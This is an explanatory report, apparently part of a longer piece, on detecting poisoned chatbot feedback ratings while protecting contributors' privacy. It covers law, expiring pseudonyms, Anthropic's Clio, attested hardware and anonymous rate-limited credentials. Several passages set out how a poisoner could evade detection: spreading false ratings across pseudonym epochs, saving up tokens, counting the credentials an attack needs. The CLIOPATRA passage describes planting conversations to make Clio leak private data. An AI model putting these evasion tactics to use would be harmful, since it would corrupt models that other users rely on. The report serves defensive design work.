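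In *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested a method for deanonymizing many people at once. A language model extracts clues from each person's writing, the system searches for profiles with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates. Among other tasks, the team tried to match Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

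These matches relied on a whole profile of someone's writing. A single short question about vitamins contains almost nothing such a method could use. The risk is greatest for people who have long, personal conversations and then press a button that sends the entire exchange. The risk also grows over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even cheaper, and says that once-anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant.

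Linking a submission to a person is easier if the service keeps the original conversation in the user's account. Anyone who can search both copies can match them word for word, without analysing writing style. Google's notice describes this kind of arrangement, in which activity is saved in the account and a disconnected copy is kept of anything reviewers have seen. Access controls can prevent such a search, but the EDPB believes an organisation should not rely on having no motive to run one, because motives change and are hard to prove.

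A defender could use the same techniques to work out which unlinked ratings share an author. That might reveal a poisoner who writes long prompts in a distinctive style, though probably not the vitamin seller. It would also recreate the link that the company promised to remove. If the company then treated the author's ratings differently, it would have difficulty arguing that the data was still anonymous.

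### Changes under discussion in 2026

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Regulators objected, and IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

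The Council, which represents the member states, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). It would keep the current definition and add a provision on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the provision, Article 25a, follows the SRB ruling. The same data could be personal for a company and its contractors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

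Privacy campaigners interpret the text very differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, says that user IDs, network addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data is personal. A chatbot company that can trace its random contributor numbers to accounts would still hold personal data if Lewis Silkin is right, but it might be able to keep years of ratings under those numbers with few legal limits if the campaigners are right.

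Neither interpretation describes current law. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations can begin. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are not final either. Public consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

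### Whether the law requires attribution

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data, and to resolve and control their effects. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, but not normally a general chatbot, so this rule usually wouldn't cover the vitamin seller's ratings.

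The article doesn't require a company to find out who submitted the poisoned data. A company that notices false ratings, removes them and retrains the model has detected the attack and responded to it without attributing it to anyone. The duty to prevent attacks might justify measures against repeat offenders, but the company can choose which measures to use. If it can show that limits on contributions and tests of the model are enough, it has a good argument that it doesn't need account histories as well.

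The article's wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers attacks through ordinary ratings. It first requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but someone who presses a thumbs-up button is an authorised user doing what the interface allows. The later reference to attacks on training data is broad enough to cover false ratings, and a regulator would probably apply it to them.

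The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15(5), do not apply yet because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The EU adopted that part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage… »* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a company that keeps account histories to meet Article 15(5) still has to justify keeping them under data protection law.

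### Security as a reason to keep the link

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows companies to process personal data when this is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Under Recital 49, network and information security is such an interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Examples include stopping malicious code and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Recital 47 similarly covers fraud prevention. In its Gemini notice, Google claims a legitimate interest in detecting fraud, abuse and security risks.

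Poisoning fits these provisions fairly well, but not perfectly, because Recital 49 is mainly about protecting stored or transmitted data and the services that handle it. Those who want to keep the link between submissions and people can also argue that poisoning harms everyone else who uses the system, so a company that deletes the link protects its contributors' privacy but exposes all its users to manipulation.

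It is hard to show that a lasting link is strictly necessary. Linking a day's ratings is easier to justify than keeping a permanent history, because the first few links help a detector most. A company would also have to explain why reading the content, or limiting how many ratings each person can send, would not be enough. If it has told users that it removes the link, a legitimate interest in security doesn't entitle it to keep the link secretly, because the GDPR also requires it to be open about what it does.

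People who oppose keeping the link between submissions and people worry more about later uses of the data than about its original purpose. They have good evidence that companies reuse security data. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided to protect their accounts.

Outsiders can also force a company to keep data. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The EDPB accounts for this possibility, warning that circumstances may force an organisation to identify someone, whatever it originally intended.

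The Council's text of the pending reform also contains Article 88bis, which, according to The Paypers, would generally make it lawful to process personal data for AI without consent. If the article becomes law, a company that had kept account histories to detect poisoning might find it easier to justify training a model on them too.

The evidence that links between submissions and people get reused is stronger than the public evidence of the attacks they are meant to stop, though a company without links is also less likely to notice such an attack. The risk of reuse is a stronger objection to a permanent record that many employees can search than to one that the company deletes within days or that only a security check can read.

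## Keeping links for a short time or in a sealed place

A company can destroy its contributor records early, or keep them where very few people or programs can read them. Either design can reduce the risk that someone reuses the records, while still letting the company compare an account's submissions with each other for a while. The designs differ most in what the company can still do when it discovers an attack months later.

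### Screening before removing the link

The simplest design is to screen the ratings before deleting the account numbers. A service could collect a month's ratings with the account numbers attached, count each account's ratings, check whether they favour one product, and mark every rating as a pass or a fail. It would then delete the account numbers and give the ratings to the engineers who train the model. If one account had given 300 thumbs-up to a vitamin brand, the screening program could detect that pattern, but the engineers would receive only 300 ratings marked "fail" and couldn't tell whether they came from one account or 300.

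This works only if the mark is crude. If the service stored its reasons, such as "account with 317 ratings, 94% positive", the description might fit only one account and would then link its ratings just as well as the account number did. The service also has to shuffle the records so that their order doesn't reveal when each rating arrived.

The main drawback is the delay. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to hold its data for a month before using it or judge each account on a few hours of activity. It could partly avoid this choice by keeping running totals for each account, such as the number of ratings sent, after deleting the links between the account and its ratings.

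A pass mark records only whether a rating passed the tests the service had at the time. If staff learn in June that an attack got through in March, they can write a better test, but they can no longer group the March ratings by account. They can still search by content and delete every rating that mentions the brand, but that would delete honest ratings too. The service also can't correct false alarms, because it can't find an honest customer's failed ratings if the customer asks for another review.

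### Pseudonyms that expire

A service may want its analysts to be able to group recent submissions without letting anyone build up a long history. It can do this with a keyed hash, which scrambles data using a secret key. With HMAC, the standard method, account *a* gets the pseudonym

*P* = HMAC(*K*ₑ, *a*)

during epoch *e*, where *K*ₑ is that epoch's key. With a weekly epoch, the procedure is as follows:

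1. At the start of the week, the service generates a long random key.
2. When a submission arrives, the service computes *P*, stores it with the submission and discards the account number.
3. During the week, analysts group submissions by *P* and run their checks.
4. At the end of the week, the service destroys every copy of the key, including backups, and generates a new one.

Once the service deletes a week's key, nobody can work out which pseudonym an account had that week, or which of the next week's pseudonyms belongs to the same account. A plain hash prevents neither kind of linking, because it never changes and anyone can recompute it. Changing the key each week doesn't help much if the service keeps the old ones, because it could run its list of accounts through every old key and rebuild each account's full history. Network addresses are no safer than account numbers, since there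 are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can quickly try them all.

Companies that count website visitors already use this method. Analyzati's *GDPR, CCPA and cookie law compliant* describes hashing a visitor's network address and browser details with a secret that the company deletes every 24 hours. Tinylytics' *How we handle visitor data* describes a similar hash whose secret changes every 12 hours. Tinylytics also uses the hash to suppress repeated bursts from one source, which is a simple defence against false data. The drawback, according to Independent Analytics, which makes similar software, is that when the secret changes daily, someone who visits every day for a week is counted as seven visitors.

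A patient poisoner benefits from the same effect. If the vitamin seller sends 200 thumbs-up in one week to a service with a weekly epoch, they all appear to come from one source, but if the seller spreads them evenly over 20 weeks, they appear to come from 20 sources that sent 10 each.

Suppose also that 100,000 honest people each rate ten answers a week, with a 50% chance of approving each one. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of approving all ten, so about 98 honest people do so every week, and the seller is one of about 99 suspects. The chance that an honest person approves all 200 answers they rate over 20 weeks is practically zero.

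If staff come across one of the seller's ratings in week 21, they can use its pseudonym to find the other nine from the same week. They can't find the remaining 190 unless they recognize them by their content. The service can't suspend the account either, because nobody can tell which account submitted the ratings.

The service could prevent this by keeping a counter on each account. Just before destroying each key, it would compute every account's pseudonym one last time and add one to the account's counter if that pseudonym gave only thumbs-up. After 20 weeks, the seller's counter would be at 20. In this example, an honest person has about a one in a million chance of reaching even three. Real people are less random, and someone who likes everything would also reach 20. The counter is a lasting record about a person, though it doesn't include what they rated. It would let the service suspend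 the account, but not find its old ratings.

Attacks are also harder to detect at the end of an epoch, because 200 ratings sent by one source around midnight on Sunday might look like 100 from each of two sources. The service could give each submission two pseudonyms, one for a week that starts on Monday and one for a week that starts on Thursday. But it must not store the two together, or anyone could use the overlapping weeks to link a regular user's whole history.

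Destroying the key also leaves each week's submissions grouped by pseudonym. If ten conversations share a pseudonym, their combined contents may reveal who wrote them. To make old submissions unlinkable, the service has to delete the pseudonyms as well.

### Dividing custody

A company can also keep the link but give it to a team that doesn't analyse the submissions. This team replaces account numbers with random codes and keeps the list that matches them. A second team analyses the coded submissions. When it finds a code with 300 ratings for one vitamin brand, it asks the first team to suspend the matching account. The analysts never learn whose account it was, and the first team never reads the ratings. The Single Resolution Board used roughly this arrangement when it sent coded comments to Deloitte and kept the list of codes itself.

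In a stricter version, the analysts receive no codes. They send the first team a batch of suspicious ratings and ask how many accounts the ratings came from. If the answer is one, the seller is exposed, while an answer of 290 suggests a popular product. The first team has to limit how many questions the analysts ask, since an analyst who could ask about every pair of ratings could work out which ones came from the same account.

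Of all these designs, divided custody works best when poisoning is discovered late. As long as the list exists, the company can find everything the seller ever sent and suspend the account. For the same reason, it protects contributors the least. Both teams usually work for the same managers, and either those managers or a court can order them to combine their data. If the first team deletes its list after a year, the company has longer to investigate, but after that it can no longer trace a code to an account.

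### Wikipedia's temporary accounts

Wikipedia combines an expiring pseudonym with divided custody. It once publicly showed the network address of anyone who edited without logging in, but now shows an automatically generated name, such as ~2025-82295-62. English Wikipedia made the change in November 2025, after more than a thousand other wikis had, according to Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*.

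Wikipedia's temporary accounts page says that a person's first edit places a cookie, a small file, in their browser. Later edits from that browser appear under the same name until the cookie expires, 90 days after it was created. Someone who clears their cookies or switches browsers gets a new name sooner. Wikipedia stores the network address behind each edit for 90 days.

Administrators can see these addresses, and so can CheckUsers, the volunteers who investigate people with several accounts. Other experienced editors can get permission too. They normally need an account at least six months old, 300 edits and some activity in the past year, though several wikis have stricter requirements. People with access can also list every temporary account that has used a given address. Wikipedia's temporary account IP viewer policy allows them to use this access only against violations of the site's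 rules, and the site logs each use.

Sealed information is hard to use without revealing it. Editors with access may say that two temporary accounts share an address when there is good reason to, but they usually may not publish the address. Even a denial can reveal information, because if an editor says that one account is not using a certain address and says nothing about the next account, readers may assume that the second one is using it. The same problem would arise in a company whose custodians answered some questions about an account and declined others.

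The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, checked whether the change affected the fight against vandalism. Wikimedia Foundation's *[Request] Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* compares the 30 days before and after the change on 18 wikis in mid-2025. It found no significant change in the share of logged-out edits that other editors reverted, the total number of blocks or the number of CheckUser investigations. But the share of blocks that were on network addresses fell from 46.3% to 20.4%. In the same summer weeks of three earlier years, that share was between 33% and 37%.

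The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* reports similar results for English and Spanish Wikipedia and two other large sites. The numbers of edits and blocks held steady, and a smaller share of blocks targeted network addresses. The investigation gives no figures for reverts.

Volunteers on English Wikipedia were less satisfied. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Update temporary account creation rate limits* describes persistent complaints about people who went through dozens of temporary accounts in a week. Some were vandals evading bans and others were well-meaning editors using private browsing windows, but both made extra work for the people checking edits. In December 2025, the foundation lowered the limit on new temporary accounts from six a day to two a day, four a week and six a month. One editor objected that dozens of people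 may share a public computer. The foundation has since worked on a tool that finds clusters of related temporary accounts, according to its *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey*.

The statistics and the complaints are compatible, because the number of blocks can stay the same while each one takes more work, and the number of reverts includes only the vandalism that someone noticed. Losing the link to the source would probably do more harm for a chatbot company's thumbs-up ratings than for Wikipedia edits, because anyone can read an edit and judge whether it is vandalism.

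Editors who discover vandalism after 90 days can still see every edit a temporary account made, because its name stays on them. But they can no longer use network addresses to find the vandal's other temporary accounts, so they have to compare writing style and choice of subject. This is easier with paragraphs of text than with clicks on a button.

### Releasing only summaries of large groups

Instead of hiding who sent each submission, a service can let its analysts see only descriptions of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with conversations between users and Claude. A small model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details. A second program turns each summary into a numerical representation, *z*, and the *k*-means method sorts these into *k* clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster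 centre *μ* and moves the centres to reduce the total

Σ |*z*ᵢ − *μ*₍ᵢ₎|²,

where *μ*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre nearest to summary *i*. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

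Clio's minimum number of accounts is a serious problem for someone trying to find poisoners. If the vitamin seller sends 300 ratings from one account, they may form a clear cluster, but Clio will discard it because the ratings all came from one account. If they came from fifty accounts, Clio might keep the cluster. An analyst would then learn that people were praising a certain kind of vitamin, but not who they were or perhaps even which brand.

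Anthropic therefore turns off some of these protections when it looks for abuse. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a different version of Clio for this purpose, without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues report that this version uncovered a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts behind the cluster and banned them. They also banned a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Grouping content detected these cases, but staff needed the link to accounts to confirm the abuse and stop it. None of the cases involved poisoned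 training data, and the paper doesn't estimate how much abuse Clio missed.

Clio usually examines a random sample, which makes small campaigns hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot for outside researchers in which each of three studies covered about 250,000 conversations. If users had held 100 million conversations in that period, a sample of that size would probably include at most one of the seller's 300. A service could instead analyse every rated conversation, which would cost about $490 per million at the 2024 rate of $48.81 per 100,000.

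The pilot also showed that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and the researchers see only the categories.

For the pilot, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular piece of software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). That should improve privacy, but it will also hide larger campaigns from anyone who sees only the summaries.

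Attackers can also poison the summaries themselves. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio to show that planted conversations can make it leak private details from another user's chat. Anthropic considers this impractical against its real system, partly because it doesn't reveal a study's sampling period until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance.

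A company that keeps only the summaries has almost nothing to work with if it discovers poisoning late. It might see that a vitamin cluster grew in March, but it couldn't remove the ratings in that cluster or ask a new question about them. A company that still has the original conversations can rerun the analysis with a better question, so its deletion schedule matters more than the design of the summaries.

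### Analysis inside attested hardware

All of these designs require users to trust that the company deletes its keys and restricts access. Some processors can provide evidence of what a company does with data. They run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area with encrypted memory that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a user's device can check which program is running in the sealed environment before sending any data, a process called remote attestation. The operator publishes the program's code for inspection, along with its hash. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the device uploads its data only if that program is the published one.

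Google uses this method to study how people use AI features on their devices. In one example, a language model sorts transcripts from the company's Recorder app by topic, and analysts see only the approximate share of each topic. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that each device encrypts its upload and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself in a trusted execution environment, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. They add random noise to the totals to satisfy differential privacy, which requires that for any set of results *S*,

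Pr[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[ *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* ] + δ.

*M* is the analysis, and *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ by one upload. When ε and δ are small, any result is almost equally likely whether or not a given upload is included, so the results reveal very little about that upload.

Google records the permitted programs in a public log. Outsiders can build these programs from the published code, confirm that they match the log, and check that the system processes data only in protected hardware and adds the promised noise. They can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The log also leaves out the exact question the language model answers about each upload, because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on it.

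The guarantee depends on the hardware, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent leaks through clues such as timing, memory access patterns or the length of encrypted data. Since 2025, researchers have also published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server gets around this kind of protection with inexpensive equipment. This is a particular concern here because the company that the design is supposed to keep out operates the servers and has physical access to them.

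A service could use the same hardware to look for poisoners. A program inside it could group ratings by account, discard the suspicious ones and release only the total, so that no employee saw the links. Google's system doesn't yet do this. It limits how much one upload can affect the results, but treats every upload separately, so 300 uploads from one device count as 300. Cheu and colleagues plan to add an identifier inside the encrypted upload, which would let the system group a person's uploads over a period such as a week and limit their combined effect. The identifier would change periodically, and an attacker who controlled the device could presumably change it more often unless something else verified it.

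Differential privacy also restricts what a detector can do. The program can't report that a particular source looks malicious, because its results must depend very little on any one contributor. Under the planned rules, it also couldn't compare contributors with each other before computing the total, because one person's data must not affect how the system processes another's. It could apply a fixed limit of ten ratings per person, but it couldn't discard the people whose ratings differ most from everyone else's.

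An attack discovered late is especially hard to correct in this system. Each device attaches its list of permitted programs when it uploads data, so a detector that Google wrote after an attack couldn't run on data already collected. The system also limits how many times it can use an upload, sometimes to once, and the key service erases old keys. If the vitamin seller's ratings had already gone into a published total, Google could collect new data and use a better detector on it, but it couldn't recompute the old total to exclude those ratings.

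## Limiting submissions per contributor without knowing who they are

A service that deletes keys, divides custody or seals data in hardware still receives the link between a person and a submission first. Cryptography lets a service limit each person to, say, 20 ratings a week without ever receiving that link. The service hands out a limited supply of anonymous credentials, often to people it can identify.

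### Signing a token without seeing it

The simplest way to limit submissions without identifying contributors is with a blind signature, which lets someone sign a message without seeing it, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Privacy Pass, a protocol built on this idea, began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from repeated CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026). Apple now uses it in its Private Relay service, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describes the protocol's general design in RFC 9576.

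Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the most widely used version, which uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *N*.

1. The contributor logs in, and the issuer checks that the account has tokens left for the week.
2. The contributor's device picks a random number *m*, the future token, and blinds it with another random number *r*. It sends the issuer only *m*′ = *m* *r*ᵉ.
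3. The issuer signs the blinded number by computing *s*′ = (*m*′)ᵈ, which equals *m*ᵈ *r*.
4. The device divides by *r* to unblind the signature, leaving *s* = *m*ᵈ.
5. Later, the device redeems the token by sending *m* and *s* with a rating. The collector checks that *s*ᵉ = *m* and that nobody has already spent *m*.

Small numbers can show why the issuer can't match a token to the request it signed, though in a real system *N* has more than 600 digits and the issuer signs a scrambled form of *m*. Let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and reduce each result to its remainder after division by 33. If the token is 5 and *r* is 2, the device calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer returns 7⁷, which reduces to 28, and the device divides that by *r* to get 14. The signature is valid because 14³ reduces to 5, the token. While signing, the issuer saw only 7 and 28. A device with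 the token 2 and *r* = 26 would also have sent 7, so when a 5 arrives with a rating, the issuer can't tell whether it signed that token for this person or for someone else.

Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that this protection doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult. Even with unlimited computing power, an issuer that shared all its records with the collector could not match a spent token to the moment it was issued.

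The issuer could still match tokens to people in other ways. If a device fetches a token and uses it a second later, the issuer can link the two events by their timing. An issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key, so devices need some way to check that everyone gets the same key. People are usually logged in when they talk to a chatbot, so the device would have to send the rated conversation separately, through a channel that hides its network address, and the company could not keep a matching copy in the user's account.

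The issuer sets a cap by giving each account 20 tokens a week. Unspent tokens remain valid until the issuer changes its key, so unless it does that every week, the vitamin seller could save tokens for 15 weeks and then send all 300 ratings in one afternoon. Each token also requires a separate signature and about half a kilobyte of traffic. This overhead is negligible for ratings, but it accumulates on a website that requires a token with every page.

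### Counting with one credential

A device can also obtain a single credential and derive all its tokens from it. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, describe how this works in a design known as ARC. The credential contains a secret number *k* that only the device knows. For each rating, the device picks a counter *i* that it hasn't yet used that week, from 0 to 19, and computes a tag:

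*t* = (*k* + *i*)⁻¹ *H*(*c*).

Here *c* is the context, such as "ratings, week 23", and *H* turns it into a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but today's computers can't feasibly recover the number from the result. The device sends *t* and *i* with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the collector verify that the tag comes from a genuine credential without revealing *k*.

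The collector checks the proof, confirms that *i* is below 20 and looks for *t* among the tags it has already received that week. Twenty counters produce twenty tags that look unrelated. To send a twenty-first rating, the device has to reuse a counter, say 7, which produces the same tag as before. The collector drops the extra rating. It learns that two ratings share a source, but it can't connect them to the other nineteen. The next week, *c* changes and so do all the tags, so the device can send another twenty ratings without contacting the issuer again.

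Sending the counter openly gives away a little information, since two ratings numbered 7 with different tags must come from different people. One participant at an IETF meeting in July 2025 argued for hiding it (Trouton, 2025, *IETF 123 privacy pass notes*). The device would then also have to prove that the hidden counter is within range. Cloudflare illustrates such a proof with the number 12. The device shows that it has hidden binary digits, here 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that their place values add up to the hidden number, here 8 + 4 + 0 + 0. Since four binary digits can't represent anything above 15, this also proves that the number is at most 15. A limit that isn't a power of two takes a little more work.

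### Why the IETF abandoned ARC

An IETF working group adopted ARC in October 2025 and dropped it nine months later because of quantum computers, which Patton thinks could arrive as early as 2029. A powerful enough one could work out from a tag the number that multiplied *H*(*c*), and from that *k* + *i*. One person's values of *k* + *i* all lie within 20 of each other, while different people's secrets are almost certainly very far apart. Anyone who had stored the tags could therefore group the ratings by contributor. Because *k* stays the same from week to week, each group would include ratings from every week the credential was used.

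Quantum computers would also let attackers forge tokens, including those made with blind RSA signatures. A service can replace its signature scheme before that happens, but it can't take back tags that someone has already copied.

Patton presented a possible repair, credited to Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù, that replaces the formula with a random polynomial *f*:

*t* = *f*(*H*(*c*) + *i*).

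In this version, *H*(*c*) is a number. If *f* has degree *n*, it has *n* + 1 random coefficients, so *n* tags reveal nothing about the next one. But *n* must be at least the number of tags the credential will ever produce. At 20 ratings a week, a credential that lasted a year would need *n* = 1,040, and the computation grows in proportion to *n*. Patton considered the repair impractical for high limits.

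The group stopped work on the draft by Yun and colleagues on 22 July 2026 because it could not develop an attractive version that stayed unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the draft's history page. The draft and its companion, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, expired on 3 September. The group did not report that anyone had broken ARC with an ordinary computer.

### Credits instead of counters

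*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes the main alternative, ACT, a scheme for spending credits anonymously. An ACT credential holds a hidden balance, such as 20 credits for the week, and a one-time serial number. To send a rating, the device reveals the serial number and proves that the balance is at least one. The server checks that the number is new and returns a replacement credential with one credit fewer and a new serial number that the server can't see.

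When the server issues a credential, it receives the serial number *k* only in the form

*kG* + *rH*,

where *r* is random and *G* and *H* are fixed points on the curve. For every possible *k*, some *r* gives the same result, so a quantum computer couldn't recover *k* either. The device must wait for each replacement before it can send another rating, which might slow down a web browser but not someone rating answers. The server can also withhold the replacement after misuse.

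Cloudflare measured what the three designs cost to run, with ARC and ACT credentials good for up to 1,000 uses.

| | Blind RSA | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's computing time for 1,000 submissions | 2.7 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Time to check one submission | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Data sent with each submission | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
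| Past submissions stay unlinkable if quantum computers arrive | Yes | No | Yes |

ACT is the slowest to check, but one processor core could still check a million ratings in half an hour. Both ARC and ACT require the collector to have the issuer's secret key, so they suit a company that issues its own credentials better than one that relies on outside issuers.

No finished standard has replaced ARC. The most likely successor is a broader design that came out of a workshop in London in May 2026. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) lists Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify among Cloudflare's partners in the project, known as PACT. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) is a draft based on the design. In MoLE, an *Anchor*, such as a shop or email provider that already knows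 the user, gives them an endorsement. The user exchanges it for a credential from a *Moderator*, which enforces the limits and learns only that one of the Anchors it trusts gave the endorsement.

Their companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), offers three kinds of credential, of which only ACT provides every property the architecture requires. Much of the draft is still unwritten, including the rules for changing keys, but at least one other project has already switched to MoLE. The IETF's draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) was based on ARC in April 2026 and used MoLE with ACT by July.

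### How Cliqz made only the excess linkable

All these designs are mainly concerned with web browsing. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) addresses the poisoning problem directly. The researchers worked at Cliqz, a German company that made a browser and a search engine and used data on its users' searches to improve its rankings. Cliqz didn't want to be able to link one person's searches to each other, but without those links, one person could send thousands of invented searches to promote a website.

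Cliqz used Direct Anonymous Attestation, a kind of signature originally meant to let a computer prove that it contains a genuine security chip without revealing which one. Each signature includes a short text called a *basename*, *b*, and a tag computed from the basename and the signer's secret *g*:

tag = *H*(*b*)ᵍ.

Two signatures by the same person have the same tag if the basenames are the same, and are unlinkable otherwise. Cliqz's idea was to dictate the basename, so that people who stay within the limits never have to repeat one. A basename has three parts:

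( digest of the message, ⌊time / *K*⌋, counter ), with 0 ≤ counter < *L*.

⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so the middle part changes once every *K* units of time. *L* is the number of messages a person may send in that period. The digest determines which messages count towards the same limit. If it is always "search data", the rule limits all of a person's messages together, and if it includes the search itself, the rule limits repeats of that search.

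Catarineu and colleagues illustrate this with two rules, which limit each person to five searches a day and one report a day of any particular search. The browser signs each message twice, once for each rule. A report of a search for hotels in Paris might carry the basenames "search data, 12 February, 3" and "search data, hotel paris, 12 February, 0". The collector recomputes both basenames from the message and the date, checks the signatures and drops the message if it has already received either tag. To report the same search again that day, an attacker would have to reuse the second basename, which would repeat its tag. The digest has to treat "Hotels in Paris" and "hotel paris" as the same search, or an attacker could get around the rule by rewording.

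The browser uses its counters in a scrambled order, because counting up from zero would reveal which messages came early in someone's day. It also waits a random time between messages. The collector can still tell that two messages with the same basename and different tags came from different people, but the team considers this harmless with tens of thousands of users.

Every three days, the issuer changes its key, and each browser has to request a new credential, identifying itself with a lasting public key. The issuer therefore knows which browsers are entitled to contribute, and can look for suspicious patterns in their requests without examining anyone's data. Changing the key also resets every counter, so Cliqz couldn't have enforced a weekly limit without keeping its keys for longer.

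The issuer could link submissions to one person by giving credentials only to them, since every submission would then be theirs. Catarineu and colleagues can't prevent this, but they point out that the company would receive no data from anyone else in the meantime. The issuer could also show different public keys to different users to divide them into small groups. Browsers guard against this by fetching the keys anonymously and stopping all contributions if a key changes ahead of schedule.

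The paper's abstract gives a throughput of up to 125 messages a second for a sender and 140 for the collector, but the detailed timings suggest higher rates. Signing took 5 milliseconds in a browser, or 200 messages a second, and checking took 6.8 milliseconds, or about 147 a second per processor core. Users sent three or four messages a minute on average, so one core could serve roughly 2,500 people at a time if each message had one signature. When the team sent messages through Tor to hide network addresses, 95% arrived within about 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds without Tor. The delay does little harm because nobody is waiting for a search report.

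The system was running for a few million users in 2018. Cliqz closed its browser and search engine in 2020. Some former Cliqz staff went on to develop search technology that Brave, another browser company, bought. Brave's Web Discovery Project, which collects search data from volunteers, grew out of Cliqz's work.

The paper measures speed but not how much poison the rules kept out. The rules also don't test whether a message is true. In the paper's example of a map service, the rules would let an attacker report one false location every five minutes. They also assume that an attacker can't profitably obtain many credentials.

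### How many credentials an attack needs

In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 false ratings were enough to change a small model's choice between two headlines. With a cap of 20 a week, an attacker who wants to send 100 ratings in one week needs five credentials. In general, an attack with *A* submissions over *w* weeks, under a weekly cap of *L*, needs

⌈ *A* / (*L* *w*) ⌉

credentials, rounded up. This is the number of accounts in the attack-cost formula for Chatbot Arena, except that here the service can't tell which submissions came from the same one.

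| Weekly cap | Credentials for 100 ratings in one week | Credentials for 100 ratings over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 |

A lone attacker who can wait five weeks needs only one credential under the cap of 20. A cap is therefore most useful when the service retrains often on recent data, or when the attacker has a deadline such as a product launch.

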